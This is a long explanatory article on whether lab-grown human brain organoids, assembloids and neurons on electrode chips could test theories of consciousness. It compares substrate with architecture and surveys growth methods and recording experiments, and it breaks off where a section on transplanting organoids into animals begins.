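# Brain organoids and neurons on chips as tests of theories of consciousness

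## Background: theories of consciousness and the case for testing them on living neurons

Biologists can grow human nerve cells outside the body and keep them alive for a year or more. Some form small clumps of tissue that resemble parts of a developing brain. Others live on a grid of electrodes and exchange signals with a computer, and some researchers have moved the clumps into the brains of living animals. Most of this work is medical, because the tissue lets scientists study human brain development and disease without experimenting on a person. In recent years, philosophers and neuroscientists have also proposed using it to study the much older question of what a physical system needs in order to have experiences. Researchers can now arrange living nerve cells in ways not found in nature, where they occur almost only in animals whose nervous systems were shaped by evolution.

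### What the words mean

Consciousness here means having subjective experience of any kind, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. Someone who smells coffee or has a vivid dream is conscious in this sense, while someone under deep general anaesthesia, as far as anyone can tell, is not. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes this from access consciousness, which means only that information is available across a system for reasoning, speech or action. The two usually occur together in people, and theorists disagree about whether one can occur without the other.

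Sentience is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as toothache or the relief when it stops. A creature that saw colours but had no experiences that felt good or bad would be conscious without being sentient. Authors don't always use the word this way. Lavazza (2021), in *‘Consciousnessoids’*, uses "sentience" in one place for bare awareness and in another for sensitivity to pleasure and pain.

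The other two terms concern what might produce experience. A system's substrate is what it consists of, and its architecture is how its parts connect and what processing those connections allow. For example, if the bulbs in a string of Christmas lights are wired one after another, a single dead bulb darkens the whole string, but if they are wired side by side, the rest stay lit. Both strings have the same substrate of bulbs and copper but different architectures.

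Much of the dispute about consciousness is over whether it depends on its substrate, the physical medium that produces it. A game of chess can be played with wooden pieces or on a phone screen, but digestion takes real acids and enzymes, so a computer simulation of a stomach digests nothing, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out. People who think consciousness is like chess in this respect are often computational functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a computation. *Does neural computation feel like something?* identifies substrate independence, the idea that the physical medium makes no difference, as an assumption built into that position.

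### The main theories

Nerves in the foot send signals all day, but people only occasionally feel their shoes. A theory of consciousness is partly an attempt to explain what changes when they do.

According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), a signal becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain. Many specialised circuits process signals in parallel without any conscious experience. These signals compete, and the winner spreads through long-range connections to the circuits for memory, speech and movement. Someone who becomes conscious of a tight shoe can then complain about it or bend down and loosen it. Critics argue that GNWT explains access consciousness but leaves open why broadcast should feel like anything.

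Recurrent processing theory requires only local feedback loops, not a brain-wide broadcast. On this theory, signals first sweep from lower to higher areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, without producing experience. Experience begins when the higher areas send signals back down and the two levels start to influence each other. Feedback loops occur all over the brain, including in circuits that nobody associates with consciousness, so the theory's supporters need to explain which loops produce experience.

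Supporters of higher-order theories hold that a state becomes conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. For example, a person feels a shoe pressing on their foot when their brain forms something like the thought "I am feeling pressure on my foot". The standard objection is a regress. If that thought is conscious, it seems to need a further thought to make it so, and so on. If it is unconscious, it is hard to see how it could make the original state conscious.

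Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from features of experience, above all that each experience is specific and unified. Its proponents then ask what a physical system would have to be like to share those features. They conclude that its parts must constrain one another's past and future states in a way that disappears when the system is divided. They identify consciousness with this integrated cause-effect structure and measure how much of it a system has with a quantity called phi. Phi depends heavily on how a system is wired. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce an example with two networks of six on-off units each. The network whose connections run mostly in one direction has a phi of 0.48, and the densely looped one has a phi of 11,452, in the theory's own units. Many researchers reject the theory.

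Other theorists tie consciousness to life, and so doubt that any description of wiring could be enough to explain it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth starts from the fact that a brain must keep its body alive, which it does partly by predicting variables such as heart rate and blood sugar. He thinks feelings are these predictions experienced from the inside. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, in *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, calls the idea that minds do not need a particular substrate a bizarre consequence of the success of computing. The philosopher Ned Block makes a more specific suggestion, the meat hypothesis, that consciousness may need both the right computation and the electrochemical machinery that carries it out in animals, in which one cell releases chemicals that open channels in the next. A computational functionalist can reply to all three that a feature of human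 and animal consciousness need not be a feature of all consciousness.

There are many more theories than these. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that counted over 200 approaches. They also cite a survey of experiments, which found that only 15% ended up challenging a theory and only 7% tested more than one theory at once. A new kind of test case would therefore be very useful, provided the theories disagree about it.

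### The confound

All these theories are based on the same few agreed cases of consciousness. People can report what they experience, and most scientists think other mammals and some other animals are conscious too. In Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth observes that the only things most people currently agree are conscious are "made of meat, not metal". They also all have brains that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Every clear case therefore has both of the candidate bases for consciousness, living neurons and an evolved brain's architecture.

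This is an ordinary confound. Suppose a baker makes good bread but has only ever used her own flour in her own oven. However long she has been baking, she can't tell whether the flour or the oven makes the bread good. To find out, she has to try her flour in another oven or another flour in her own.

Block describes the problem in terms of roles and realisers. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, such as the pattern linking an injury to distress and withdrawal. A realiser is the physical mechanism that fills the role. As Chandaria and colleagues summarise his view, we know from humans that certain roles and certain biological realisers together go with consciousness, but nobody knows whether consciousness depends on the roles, the realisers or both. People who focus on roles are more inclined to attribute experience to sophisticated AI, while those who focus on realisers are more inclined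 to attribute it to simple animals.

Comparing animal species can't separate the role of architecture from that of substrate. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that mammals, birds and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) have quite different brains but all show complex cognition, and takes this to suggest that organisation matters more than any one biological implementation. But all these animals have living neurons and living bodies, so the comparison varies architecture a little and substrate hardly at all.

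Block offers comb jellies as evidence for the opposite view. These soft-bodied sea animals may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree. At one stage of life, their nervous system seems to work almost entirely by electrical contact, with chemical signalling only at its edges. Animals with that arrangement never became strong candidates for consciousness, while animals with electrochemical nervous systems did. The observation is suggestive, but the same confound undermines it, because comb jellies also differ from mammals in the wiring and size of their nervous systems.

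Philosophers have tried to do the separation in thought instead. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out the best-known argument in its functionalist form:

1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a silicon chip that does exactly the same job. The change is negligible, so the person's experience stays the same.
2. The surgeon repeats the step, one neuron at a time, until no biological brain remains.
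3. Function never changed along the way, so the silicon brain at the end must be conscious too.

Replacing a person's neurons with chips one at a time changes the substrate while keeping the architecture fixed. The argument that experience would survive depends on its first step, that replacing a single neuron leaves experience unchanged. Someone who accepts the meat hypothesis, on which consciousness depends on biological material, can say that experience fades a little with each chip. The person would still report a full inner life, because the chips are assumed to produce the same reports as the neurons. Functionalists find this unnoticed fading very implausible. But even if a surgeon could carry out the procedure, the patient's testimony could not settle the disagreement, since both sides predict the same reports.

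AI models don't help much either. They differ from brains in both substrate and architecture, and developers train them on human language, so their fluent talk of feelings is weak evidence that they have any. Experts disagree, so their opinion is no substitute for a test. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100, but he also lists prominent theorists who think it is very distant or impossible. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) treats whether living tissue has features that no other material can replicate as an empirical question. That seems right, but it leaves open which experiment would answer it.

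### Three kinds of system

A neural organoid is a millimetre-scale, three-dimensional tissue grown from human stem cells that models part of the developing brain. A cortical organoid models the cortex. Laboratories often start with ordinary adult cells returned to an embryo-like state, then supply nutrients and sometimes chemical signals that steer the cells towards one brain region. The first report of organoids of this kind appeared in 2013. The cells sort themselves into layers and form connections by following much the same genetic programme as in a fetus. Researchers can also join two or more organoids of different types into an assembloid, in which their neurons connect. This gives researchers some control over which regions communicate.

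A transplanted organoid sits in the brain of a living animal, the host, which provides things a dish lacks, including a blood supply, a body and signals from the senses. The main scientific question is how fully the human tissue integrates with the rest of the brain. Chen, a transplant researcher, told IEEE EMBS, an engineering society for medicine and biology, that his group had shown integration to be possible but did not yet know the rules that govern it.

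A neuron-on-chip system, by contrast, uses simpler tissue and allows much tighter control. It usually consists of neurons (increasingly derived from stem cells), a life-support system, and an array of tiny electrodes that both records from the cells and stimulates them (Kagan et al., 2025). In a closed-loop system, the computer lets the neurons' activity change the signals they receive next. The best-known example is DishBrain. *Playing Brains* describes how Kagan's team connected human and rodent neurons to a simulated game much like Pong. The neurons' firing moved the paddle, and the state of the game determined which signals the electrodes sent back.

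### Sorting the cases by substrate and architecture

Put substrate on one side and architecture on the other, and these systems fill a gap in the evidence.

| | Brain-like architecture | Architecture unlike a brain's |
|---|---|---|
| **Living neurons** | Healthy brains of humans and other animals; a transplanted organoid counts here as part of its host's brain | Neural organoids and assembloids; neuron-on-chip systems |
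| **Silicon** | Simulations of brains, none of which yet reproduces a whole human one | AI models such as large language models |

Laboratories can now compare a healthy brain with an organoid or a neuron-on-chip system, which keeps the living neurons but changes their arrangement. Comparing a healthy brain with a complete silicon copy would keep the arrangement and change the material, as in the replacement argument, but no such copy of a human brain exists. Comparing a silicon brain with a language model would keep the silicon and change the architecture.

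Comparing an organoid with an AI model is not a clean test of whether living tissue matters for consciousness, because the two differ in architecture as well as substrate. Both lack a brain's architecture, but in very different ways. A fair comparison would need a software network with the same connections as the culture in the dish. Comparing a healthy brain with an AI model has the same problem, since they also differ in both respects. Theorists would disagree most sharply about an organoid and a faithful silicon copy of a brain. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue should expect experience to be more likely in the organoid than in the copy, and a computational functionalist should expect the reverse.

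Both labels in the table are crude. A supporter of GNWT takes "brain-like" to mean long-range broadcast, while a supporter of recurrent processing takes it to mean local feedback. Chandaria and colleagues call this the Specificity Problem, the difficulty of knowing which features of the human case consciousness requires and which merely accompany it. Proponents of IIT care about the physical causes and effects inside the hardware, which can differ completely from those in the program it runs. In one published example, a network of four units has a phi of about 391, while a 117-unit computer that reproduces its output exactly has a phi below 6. Proponents of IIT would therefore move one of the table's entries, because by their criterion a brain simulation on an ordinary computer does not have a brain-like architecture, however accurate the simulation.

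"Living" also covers several properties. An organoid has living cells with a metabolism and the chemical signalling that interests Block, but it has no heart, gut or hormones to regulate. For Seth or Damasio, the missing body may matter more than anything in the tissue. Transplantation adds a body and a whole brain at once, while a closed loop adds something like action and sensation without a body. Living-neuron systems can therefore separate some of the properties that natural brains always combine, and each system does so differently.

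### Who proposed the test, and in what terms

Lavazza, an Italian neuroethicist, made the most direct case for testing theories of consciousness on organoids. He argues that consciousness science has not been able to reproduce the phenomenon it studies, as other sciences typically do. He suggests that organoids might become "a first direct test bed" for current theories and a benchmark for comparing them. He does not claim that any organoid is conscious or will be.

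He also notes that theories such as GNWT can't be tested simply by applying them to an organoid, because they describe an adult human brain that interacts with its surroundings, which an organoid does not resemble. He proposes instead building the specific features that a theory treats as necessary. For GNWT, this would mean an assembloid that imitates the smallest network its supporters think sufficient for conscious experience. He calls this kind of tissue a "consciousnessoid". Researchers could then examine its activity with measures from the study of sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, and compare organoids at different stages of growth. He argues that systematic negative results would also be useful, since they could rule out particular stages or conditions.

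One of his examples concerns single cells. Jaan Aru and colleagues have proposed that consciousness depends on certain large neurons in the cortex, which combine signals arriving at their upper branches with signals arriving near the cell body. Anaesthesia seems to break the connection between these two parts of the neuron. Experimenters can't interfere with that connection in human volunteers, and doing so in animals is extremely hard, but human cells in a dish would let them try. This proposal is more modest than the consciousnessoid and probably more practical, because it would test a claimed mechanism without anyone having to decide whether the cells feel anything.

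Lavazza expects the research to need organoids that model the whole brain and contain far more neurons than any available in 2021. A human brain has about 86 billion. He also acknowledges a deeper problem, which is that a consciousnessoid could not speak or behave in a way that confirmed an experience, while theories of consciousness ultimately rest on people's reports. Researchers would have evidence about the tissue's activity but no independent check on what it meant.

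In the same year, engineers of neural tissue proposed a related idea. They argued that investigators no longer have to study brains as they occur in nature, and could build a cortex with one, ten or a hundred layers to see which functions survive. They presented this as a way to test substrate independence, but in the terms used here it mostly tests architecture, since the cells are still living neurons and only their arrangement changes. The functions they had in mind were also cognitive ones in general. If a hundred-layer cortex learned as well as a natural one, that would show that learning can work with unusual wiring, but not that silicon can do what neurons do or that the tissue had any experience while it learned.

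Others have since widened the proposal. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the biologist Michael Levin wrote that bioengineering can combine evolved and designed material into minds unlike those of any natural species. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* (2023), which examines DishBrain using several theories, ends with the hope that such a system may help to work out what consciousness is. Alysson Muotri, who grows organoids to study conditions such as autism and schizophrenia, went further. He said in Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* that he and others might need to create consciousness deliberately, because a model of a human mental illness may be of limited use if it leaves out the mind.

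*The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* argues in particular for studying cultured cells in closed loops, where they receive sensory feedback and can act on an external world. These cells respond in more goal-directed and anticipatory ways than cells without either, which makes them convenient for studying the mechanisms of cognition. The paper adds that nobody knows whether these systems feel anything, because a system could in principle produce the same responses without sentience.

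## Cortical organoids and assembloids: how they are grown and what their neurons do

The case for testing theories of consciousness on cultured tissue depends on researchers being able to change how living neurons connect without changing the neurons themselves. If a new arrangement also makes the cells younger, sicker or of a different kind, substrate and architecture are confounded again. How far experimenters can avoid this depends on how the tissue grows.

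### From skin cell to firing neuron

The adult cells can come from a small skin sample. Biologists return them to an embryo-like state by switching on a few genes that are normally active only in early embryos, a method for which Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012. According to Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, the method opened up the field because laboratories no longer needed embryos. Muotri told the magazine that only a handful of groups had worked on brain organoids ten years earlier and that he had since lost count.

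A technician gathers the reprogrammed cells in a small well, where they stick together and form a ball. Chemicals then steer the ball towards becoming tissue like that of one part of the brain. *The Application and Challenges of Brain Organoids*, a review for virus researchers, gives a day-by-day recipe for forebrain tissue. In the first week, the cells receive two drugs, dorsomorphin and A83-01, which block signals that would push embryonic cells towards becoming skin, muscle or gut. Without these signals, the cells tend to become nerve tissue. In the second week, further compounds reinforce the change.

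Some laboratories leave out the chemicals and let the cells develop without guidance. Madeline Lancaster's team did this to grow the organoids it reported in 2013, and obtained tissue resembling several brain regions at once. Guidance gives more control, but it can still produce the wrong tissue. Annie Kathuria, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, told Undark that she once tried to make a cluster of peripheral nerve cells and got a brainstem organoid.

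The ball next goes into a drop of gel that supports its shape, and then into a spinning or shaking vessel that keeps oxygen and nutrients moving past it. Inside the ball, stem cells line up around small fluid-filled cavities, much as they do in a fetal brain. They divide there, and the new neurons travel outwards along fibres that the stem cells extend. Neurons of the deep cortical layers form before those of the upper layers, as in a fetus.

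Neurons take longer to start firing. According to *The Application of Brain Organoids*, a review, researchers can detect calcium signals, a common marker of neural activity, after about 50 days. They have recorded spontaneous currents at the junctions between neurons at four months. Some organoids fire little or not at all before then, and coordinated activity can take months to appear. This delay may be normal. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* cites recordings from slices of human fetal cortex in which neurons did not fire at 23 weeks of pregnancy, but those in the deeper layers did at 26 weeks.

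### Size, and what the tissue lacks

Kathuria's organoids are about a millimetre wide at one month. Organoids usually grow no wider than three to four millimetres because they have no blood vessels, so oxygen has to seep in from the surface. When the diameter doubles, the surface area grows fourfold but the volume of tissue that needs oxygen grows eightfold. *In vitro human cell culture models in a bench‐to‐bedside approach to epilepsy* explains that further growth starves the centre, which dies. To overcome this limit, researchers have tried fusing organoids with balls of blood-vessel tissue, or switching on a gene that turns some of the cells into vessel cells.

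Harvard University describes its long-lived organoids as the size of a peppercorn, with more than a million cells each. Even if a million of those cells were neurons, an organoid would have about one for every 86,000 in a human brain. But a honeybee can fly, forage and find its way home with roughly a million neurons, so the wiring must matter a great deal, as well as the number.

A mature cortex has six distinct layers. An organoid's cells settle into a rough order, but *Brain Organoids*, a review on drug testing, notes that the typical layers are absent. Young organoids also usually lack mature oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres and speed up their signals. In a living person, the cortex constantly exchanges signals with the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain that relays most sensory information. A cortical organoid has no thalamus, sense organs or distant regions to signal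 to. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, a 2026 review, therefore treats organoid activity as immature and simplified, not equivalent to that of a developed circuit. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, told Undark that organoids "don't have the right architecture" and compared them to a broom closet in a skyscraper.

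### Activity without any input

In 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Muotri and their colleagues published the best-known recordings of cortical organoids. They used a grid of electrodes to record the neurons' spontaneous activity every week for ten months. *Progress of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Technologies to Understand Genetic Epilepsy* reports that firing rates, bursts and synchrony all rose steadily, and by more than in flat cultures. The team also found nested oscillations, in which the strength of a fast rhythm rises and falls with the phase of a slower one. Drugs that interfere with glutamate, which excites neurons, or GABA, which usually inhibits them, disrupted these oscillations, so the oscillations depended on chemical signalling between cells.

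The researchers then compared the organoids with premature babies. They used electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings made through the scalp) from 39 infants between 24 and 38 weeks after conception to train a statistical model to estimate an infant's age from features such as how often bursts of activity came and how long the quiet gaps between them lasted. When they applied the model to recordings from organoids, its estimates rose with the organoids' real age.

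The experiment supports only the claim that a few summary numbers change over time in a similar direction in organoids and preterm babies, not that organoids produce a preterm baby's brain waves, as many press reports said. Any tissue whose bursts became more frequent with age might do reasonably well on such a comparison. The signals also have different origins. An EEG sums activity across centimetres of cortex that is already connected to the thalamus and the body, while the electrodes under an organoid pick up activity from a patch of tissue smaller than a pea.

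*Development and function of human cerebral cortex neural networks* reports oscillations in flat cultures of human cortical neurons about a month after the first neurons formed, so oscillations aren't a distinctive sign of brain-like structure. In the human cortex, such activity appears around the middle of pregnancy and disappears soon after birth, so it is typical of a developing cortex. Even if an organoid's activity exactly matched that of a very preterm infant, this would not show whether the organoid has experiences, because scientists also disagree about whether the youngest preterm infants have any.

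In *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, Sharf, van der Molen and colleagues (2022) later used denser electrode arrays to study how the neurons are connected. They inferred connections from the timing of spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons fire, and found many weak connections around a core of a few strong ones. In these untrained organoids, a benzodiazepine, a sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA, made firing more uniform across the network and reduced the share of weak connections.

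In 2025, several of the same researchers reported in *Preconfigured neuronal firing sequences in human brain organoids* that groups of neurons in both human and mouse organoids fired in a consistent order during spontaneous bursts. The same kind of sequence appeared in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in cultures of cortical cells that had been separated and left to form new connections on a flat surface. The researchers concluded that such sequences come from the way the tissue assembles itself and not from experience of the world.

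*Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* had already linked Sharf's 2022 results to the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's view that the brain comes with its own organised activity, which the senses adjust but do not create.

Neurons in a self-organised organoid behave differently from neurons that have been separated, which destroys their original arrangement. This is among the most useful results here for the question of architecture. The comparison is imperfect, because separating cells also kills some of them and removes their three-dimensional surroundings. But it does show that an organoid has an organisation that a random mass of neurons lacks, even though neither resembles an adult brain.

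### Organoids that live for years

Most recordings come from young tissue. Paola Arlotta, a Harvard neuroscientist, told The Transmitter (*Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule*) that the quality of organoids usually declines after three or four months, which corresponds to the second trimester of pregnancy. Her group kept some cortical organoids alive for more than five years, about three times the previous record. *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years* (Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) reported the results as a preprint, and Nature published them in August 2026. According to Scientific American, the group cultured some organoids for two more years after documenting the first five.

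The researchers tracked age through DNA methylation, chemical tags that build up on DNA in a fairly regular pattern as cells get older. The tags accumulated on a schedule similar to a human brain's. Gene activity also shifted from a fetal pattern towards one seen after birth, and neurons developed more mature spines, the small bumps where they receive signals. This happened without a body or sensory experience, which suggests that much of the timetable is internal to the cells.

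ScienceAlert (2026) reports a progressive decline in neurons in these organoids, although some survived for nearly six years. The group limited the losses with a growth medium closer to the brain's own chemical environment, which kept the neurons firing. *Klotho inhibits neuronal senescence in human brain organoids* reports much earlier signs of deterioration in a different set of cultures, where markers of cellular ageing rose sharply at 10 and 13 weeks.

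A five-year-old organoid therefore has a different mixture of cells from a five-month-old one. An organoid's molecular age is also a poor guide to its circuits, because its neurons can switch on the same genes as a child's neurons without having taken part in the activity of a child's brain.

### Are they the right cells?

In a 2020 Nature paper, Aparna Bhaduri and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), compared gene activity in individual cells from cortical organoids and from human fetal cortex, sampled at several stages and from several areas. Both contained the broad classes of cortical cell, such as neural stem cells, excitatory neurons and inhibitory neurons, but the organoids had fewer clearly defined subtypes. The organoids did contain neurons with the molecular signatures of different cortical areas, but these were scattered through the tissue rather than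 grouped by area.

*Limitations of human brain organoids to study neurodegenerative diseases* also reports that some genes that mark maturing neurons, such as SATB2 and MEF2C, became more active only in the fetal tissue. The fibres that guide migrating neurons appeared after about 5 weeks in organoids but only after 15 weeks in the fetal cortex, so organoid development was fast in some respects and incomplete in others. Bhaduri's group traced much of this to stress, since the organoid cells had switched on genes that respond to low energy or trouble processing proteins. When the researchers moved organoid cells into the cortex of mice, the stress fell and the subtypes became clearer.

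Other groups have disputed the extent of the problem. *Cortical Organoids to Model Microcephaly* contrasts Bhaduri's result with a study by Pollen and colleagues, which found that the main developmental programmes were well preserved in organoids up to 105 days old. It also cites work in which organoids cultured at the boundary between air and liquid for up to a year produced the full range of cortical neuron types.

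The most direct reply is *Gruffi*, a 2022 paper named after its algorithm for finding stressed cells in organoid data. *Gruffi* compared organoid cells with fetal cells of similar age, using 65 groups of genes that tend to be active together. Most types of organoid cell matched their fetal counterparts best. The stressed neurons had almost no match among the fetal cells, which suggests that stress damages a subset of cells and leaves the rest largely intact.

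That is reassuring for someone studying a gene, who can use the algorithm to delete the stressed cells from the dataset and analyse the others. It's less reassuring for someone studying what the tissue does as a whole, because the stressed cells are still in the organoid alongside the healthy ones. A test of consciousness would have to be run on the whole organoid, including the stressed cells.

Techniques have also improved since 2020. *From Brain Organoids to Networking Assembloids* describes slicing organoids so that oxygen reaches the interior. Slicing kept the inner cells alive, and the tissue grew well-separated upper and deep layers. Growth media are better, as the Harvard work shows. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health committed $87 million to a centre for standardising organoid methods, because tissue can differ noticeably between laboratories, or between batches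 in one laboratory. None of these improvements gives a cortical organoid a thalamus or a sense organ. To add those, researchers have to join tissues together.

### Joining regions

Researchers first built assembloids to supply the inhibitory neurons that cortical organoids lack. In a fetus, most of the cortex's inhibitory neurons form in a lower part of the forebrain and then migrate upwards, so a purely cortical organoid begins with very few. Nautilus' *Mini-Brains Go Modular* describes how three groups solved this at about the same time by growing the two regions separately and then letting them fuse. In one of these experiments, by Birey and colleagues, inhibitory neurons migrated into the cortical half in jumps, as they do in a fetus, and formed working connections with the neurons there.

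*GABAergic interneuron diversity and organization* reports that fused organoids produced complex oscillations that purely cortical ones did not, and concludes that inhibitory neurons make a network complex. It also notes that inhibitory neurons in cortical organoids rose to around 15% of the total after ten months, as the organoids' activity became more complex.

Fusion is an awkward test of architecture because it also changes the substrate. Besides connecting two regions, it adds a type of cell that was scarce before. If someone claimed that a fused organoid had some marker of consciousness because it had two interacting parts, a critic could fairly reply that the marker came from the extra inhibitory cells.

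*Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models of intrinsic cortical network assembly* (2026) grew organoids of the upper and lower mouse forebrain separately, without fusing them, and tracked their activity over time. Both types wired themselves into small-world networks, in which most neurons connect to near neighbours but a few shortcuts keep every part within a short distance of every other. The lower-forebrain organoids developed more refined activity and more distinct modules, which correlated with a larger share of one type of inhibitory neuron.

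### The sensory-pathway assembloid

The most ambitious assembloid so far copies the route that pain and touch signals take to the brain. In *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway*, published in Nature in 2025, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford grew four kinds of organoid and joined them in a row:

1. Sensory neurons, which in a person would reach into the skin.
2. The dorsal spinal cord, where those neurons hand on their signals.
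3. The thalamus.
4. The cortex.

The researchers traced connections between the parts with a modified rabies virus, which crosses from one neuron to the neurons that feed into it. Sensory neurons had connected to spinal neurons, and spinal neurons to thalamic ones. The researchers then applied capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, which activates receptors on pain-sensing neurons. Calcium imaging showed a coordinated response along the assembloid. Activity also became synchronised across the four parts without any stimulus.

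The group then altered a single gene, SCN9A, which encodes a sodium channel that pain-sensing neurons use. People who lack a working copy of the gene cannot feel pain, and certain other variants cause extreme pain. Losing the channel disrupted the synchrony across the assembloid, and a variant linked to a severe pain disorder made the parts fire together too much.

This experiment studied disease, but its design suits consciousness research unusually well. It changed one molecular component while keeping the four parts in the same order, so it varied the substrate and held the overall layout fixed. Comparing a fused organoid with an unfused one can't do that. The experiment still doesn't fully separate substrate from layout, because a missing channel changes how neurons fire, and firing affects which connections they keep.

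The assembloid models only the upward route to the cortex. Its cortical part doesn't control any muscles, and it lacks the other brain regions that respond to pain in a person, such as those involved in emotion. Whether tissue like this could suffer depends on far more than its response to capsaicin.

Other researchers want to join more regions at once. In July 2025, Kathuria's group reported a multi-region organoid that combined brainstem-like tissue, cortical tissue and the cells that line blood vessels. It was about as big as a small blueberry, and Kathuria described it to Undark as a rudimentary model of a fetal brain. Including vessel tissue makes sense at that size. The multi-region organoid differs from a cortical one in at least its regions and cell types, and possibly in its oxygen supply.

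### Changing the number of parts and nothing else

Yoshiho Ikeuchi's group at the University of Tokyo avoids some of these difficulties by connecting organoids of the same type instead of fusing different types. The researchers place several organoids in separate chambers joined by narrow channels, and the neurons send bundles of axons, the long fibres that carry outgoing signals, through the channels to neighbouring organoids. *Connecting Brain Organoids to Build Dynamic Neural Networks*, the group's own account, describes networks of two, three and four organoids, including closed loops. Networks with more organoids had longer periods of activity, more bursts and more varied patterns. The University of Tokyo's *What are neural organoids?* shows a network of 18. The advantage of these networks is that all their parts are of one kind, which also means they aren't assembloids by the definition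 used here.

In 2026, Chow, Ikeuchi and colleagues used connected organoids to test whether a network's layout affects how it changes with stimulation. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) describes the design of their study, which was published in Communications Biology. The researchers put one, two or three organoids on chips covered in tiny electrodes and let them connect for more than two weeks. Then, every day for two weeks, they stimulated two sites on each chip, 100 times per site, and recorded the response elsewhere. They tested whether a machine-learning program could identify the stimulated site from the response.

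The researchers had picked pairs of sites that the program could not tell apart at the start, so it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. After two weeks, responses on the chips with one or two organoids were still hard to distinguish. On the chips with three, the responses had become clearly different from each other, and also faster and more stable. Three-organoid networks that had not received the daily pulses did not show this change.

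Sites chosen for an unusually poor result can be expected to improve somewhat on a second measurement by chance alone. But chance would have improved results in the single organoids, the pairs and the unstimulated networks just as much, so it doesn't explain the result.

The three-organoid networks changed with repeated stimulation, so they learned something in a broad sense, as headlines reported. However, a computer program told the two signals apart, and the organoids did not use the difference between them for anything.

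The experiment's layouts also differed in more than the number of organoids, so it doesn't show that three are better than two. With one organoid, both stimulation sites were in the tissue being recorded. With two, both sites were in one organoid and the recording came from the other. With three, each site was in its own organoid and the recording came from the third. Only this last layout, the successful one, kept the two signals in separate organoids before they converged, which a pair can't do while leaving one free to record from. Each stimulated organoid on a three-organoid chip also received half as many pulses as the one on a two-organoid chip. Testing a network of three with both sites in the same organoid would help to show whether the extra organoid or the separation of the signals made the difference.

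A second study, which compared one organoid with three, is harder to interpret. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* converted readings from a touch sensor into electrical pulses, and a computer then tried to identify the Braille letter from the tissue's response. According to *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), three organoids did significantly better than one, for reasons the scientists don't understand. One possibility is that three organoids give the computer more signals to work with, whether or not their arrangement matters. The Braille paper describes the work as a study of encoding and decoding, not as a test of learning.

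### What changes along with the architecture

Of these preparations, the Tokyo chips come closest to varying architecture alone. All the organoids are grown by the same protocol, and each stays small, so adding another doesn't starve the cells at the centre of any of them. But neurons tend to survive better when they are active and have targets to connect to, so a third organoid could affect the health of the other two.

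To reduce the remaining confounds, researchers could use DNA methylation to match organoids by age, count the cell types in each tissue after the recordings, and measure oxygen near the centre. They could also add inhibitory neurons to a cortical organoid without adding a second region, which would separate the two effects of fusion. The table lists the main preparations and the neuronal features that change with each. "Possibly" marks a change that is likely on biological grounds but that the experiments above did not establish.

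| Preparation | What experimenters vary on purpose | Maturity | Cell mix | Oxygen supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cortical organoid, compared with fetal cortex | Removes the body, the senses and long-range connections | Some features arrive early and others not at all | Fewer subtypes; few inhibitory neurons at first | Poor towards the centre |
| Organoid kept for years | Time in culture | Gene activity and spines approach those seen after birth | Neurons decline | Still limited to what seeps in from the surface |
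| Sliced organoid | Thickness | Reaches later stages of layering | More cells survive; upper and deep layers separate | Better |
| Separated cells regrown on a flat surface | Removes the tissue's own organisation | Connections have to form again | Possibly changes, because separation kills some cells | Possibly better, because the culture is thin |
| Cortical and lower-forebrain assembloid | Adds a second region | Possibly changes, through the new inhibitory signals | Many more inhibitory neurons | Possibly worse, if the fused tissue is thicker |
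| Sensory-pathway assembloid | Adds a chain of regions leading to the cortex | Possibly uneven between the four parts | Adds sensory, spinal and thalamic neurons | Possibly worse where the parts join |
| Multi-region organoid with vessel tissue | Adds several regions at once | Possibly changes, through signals from the added tissue | Adds brainstem and blood-vessel cells | Possibly better from the vessel tissue, or worse from the larger size |
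| Connected organoids on a chip | Number of parts and where signals enter | Possibly changes, through new connections and daily stimulation | Same starting recipe | Little change, because each organoid stays small |

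## Human organoids transplanted into animal brains

An animal host can give an organoid the blood supply, sensory input and body that it lacks in a dish. The host's blood vessels grow into the organoid, and its nerve fibres bring in signals from the eyes, skin or whiskers. The organoid's own nerve fibres can grow out to the circuits that move the animal.

People who doubt that organoids have experiences often point to one of these gaps. Lancaster, for example, told Scientific American that neurons without input and output may exchange signals without producing anything like human thought. A transplant supplies both. But it joins the organoid to an animal that most scientists think is conscious, so signs of experience in the animal are weak evidence that the organoid has experiences.

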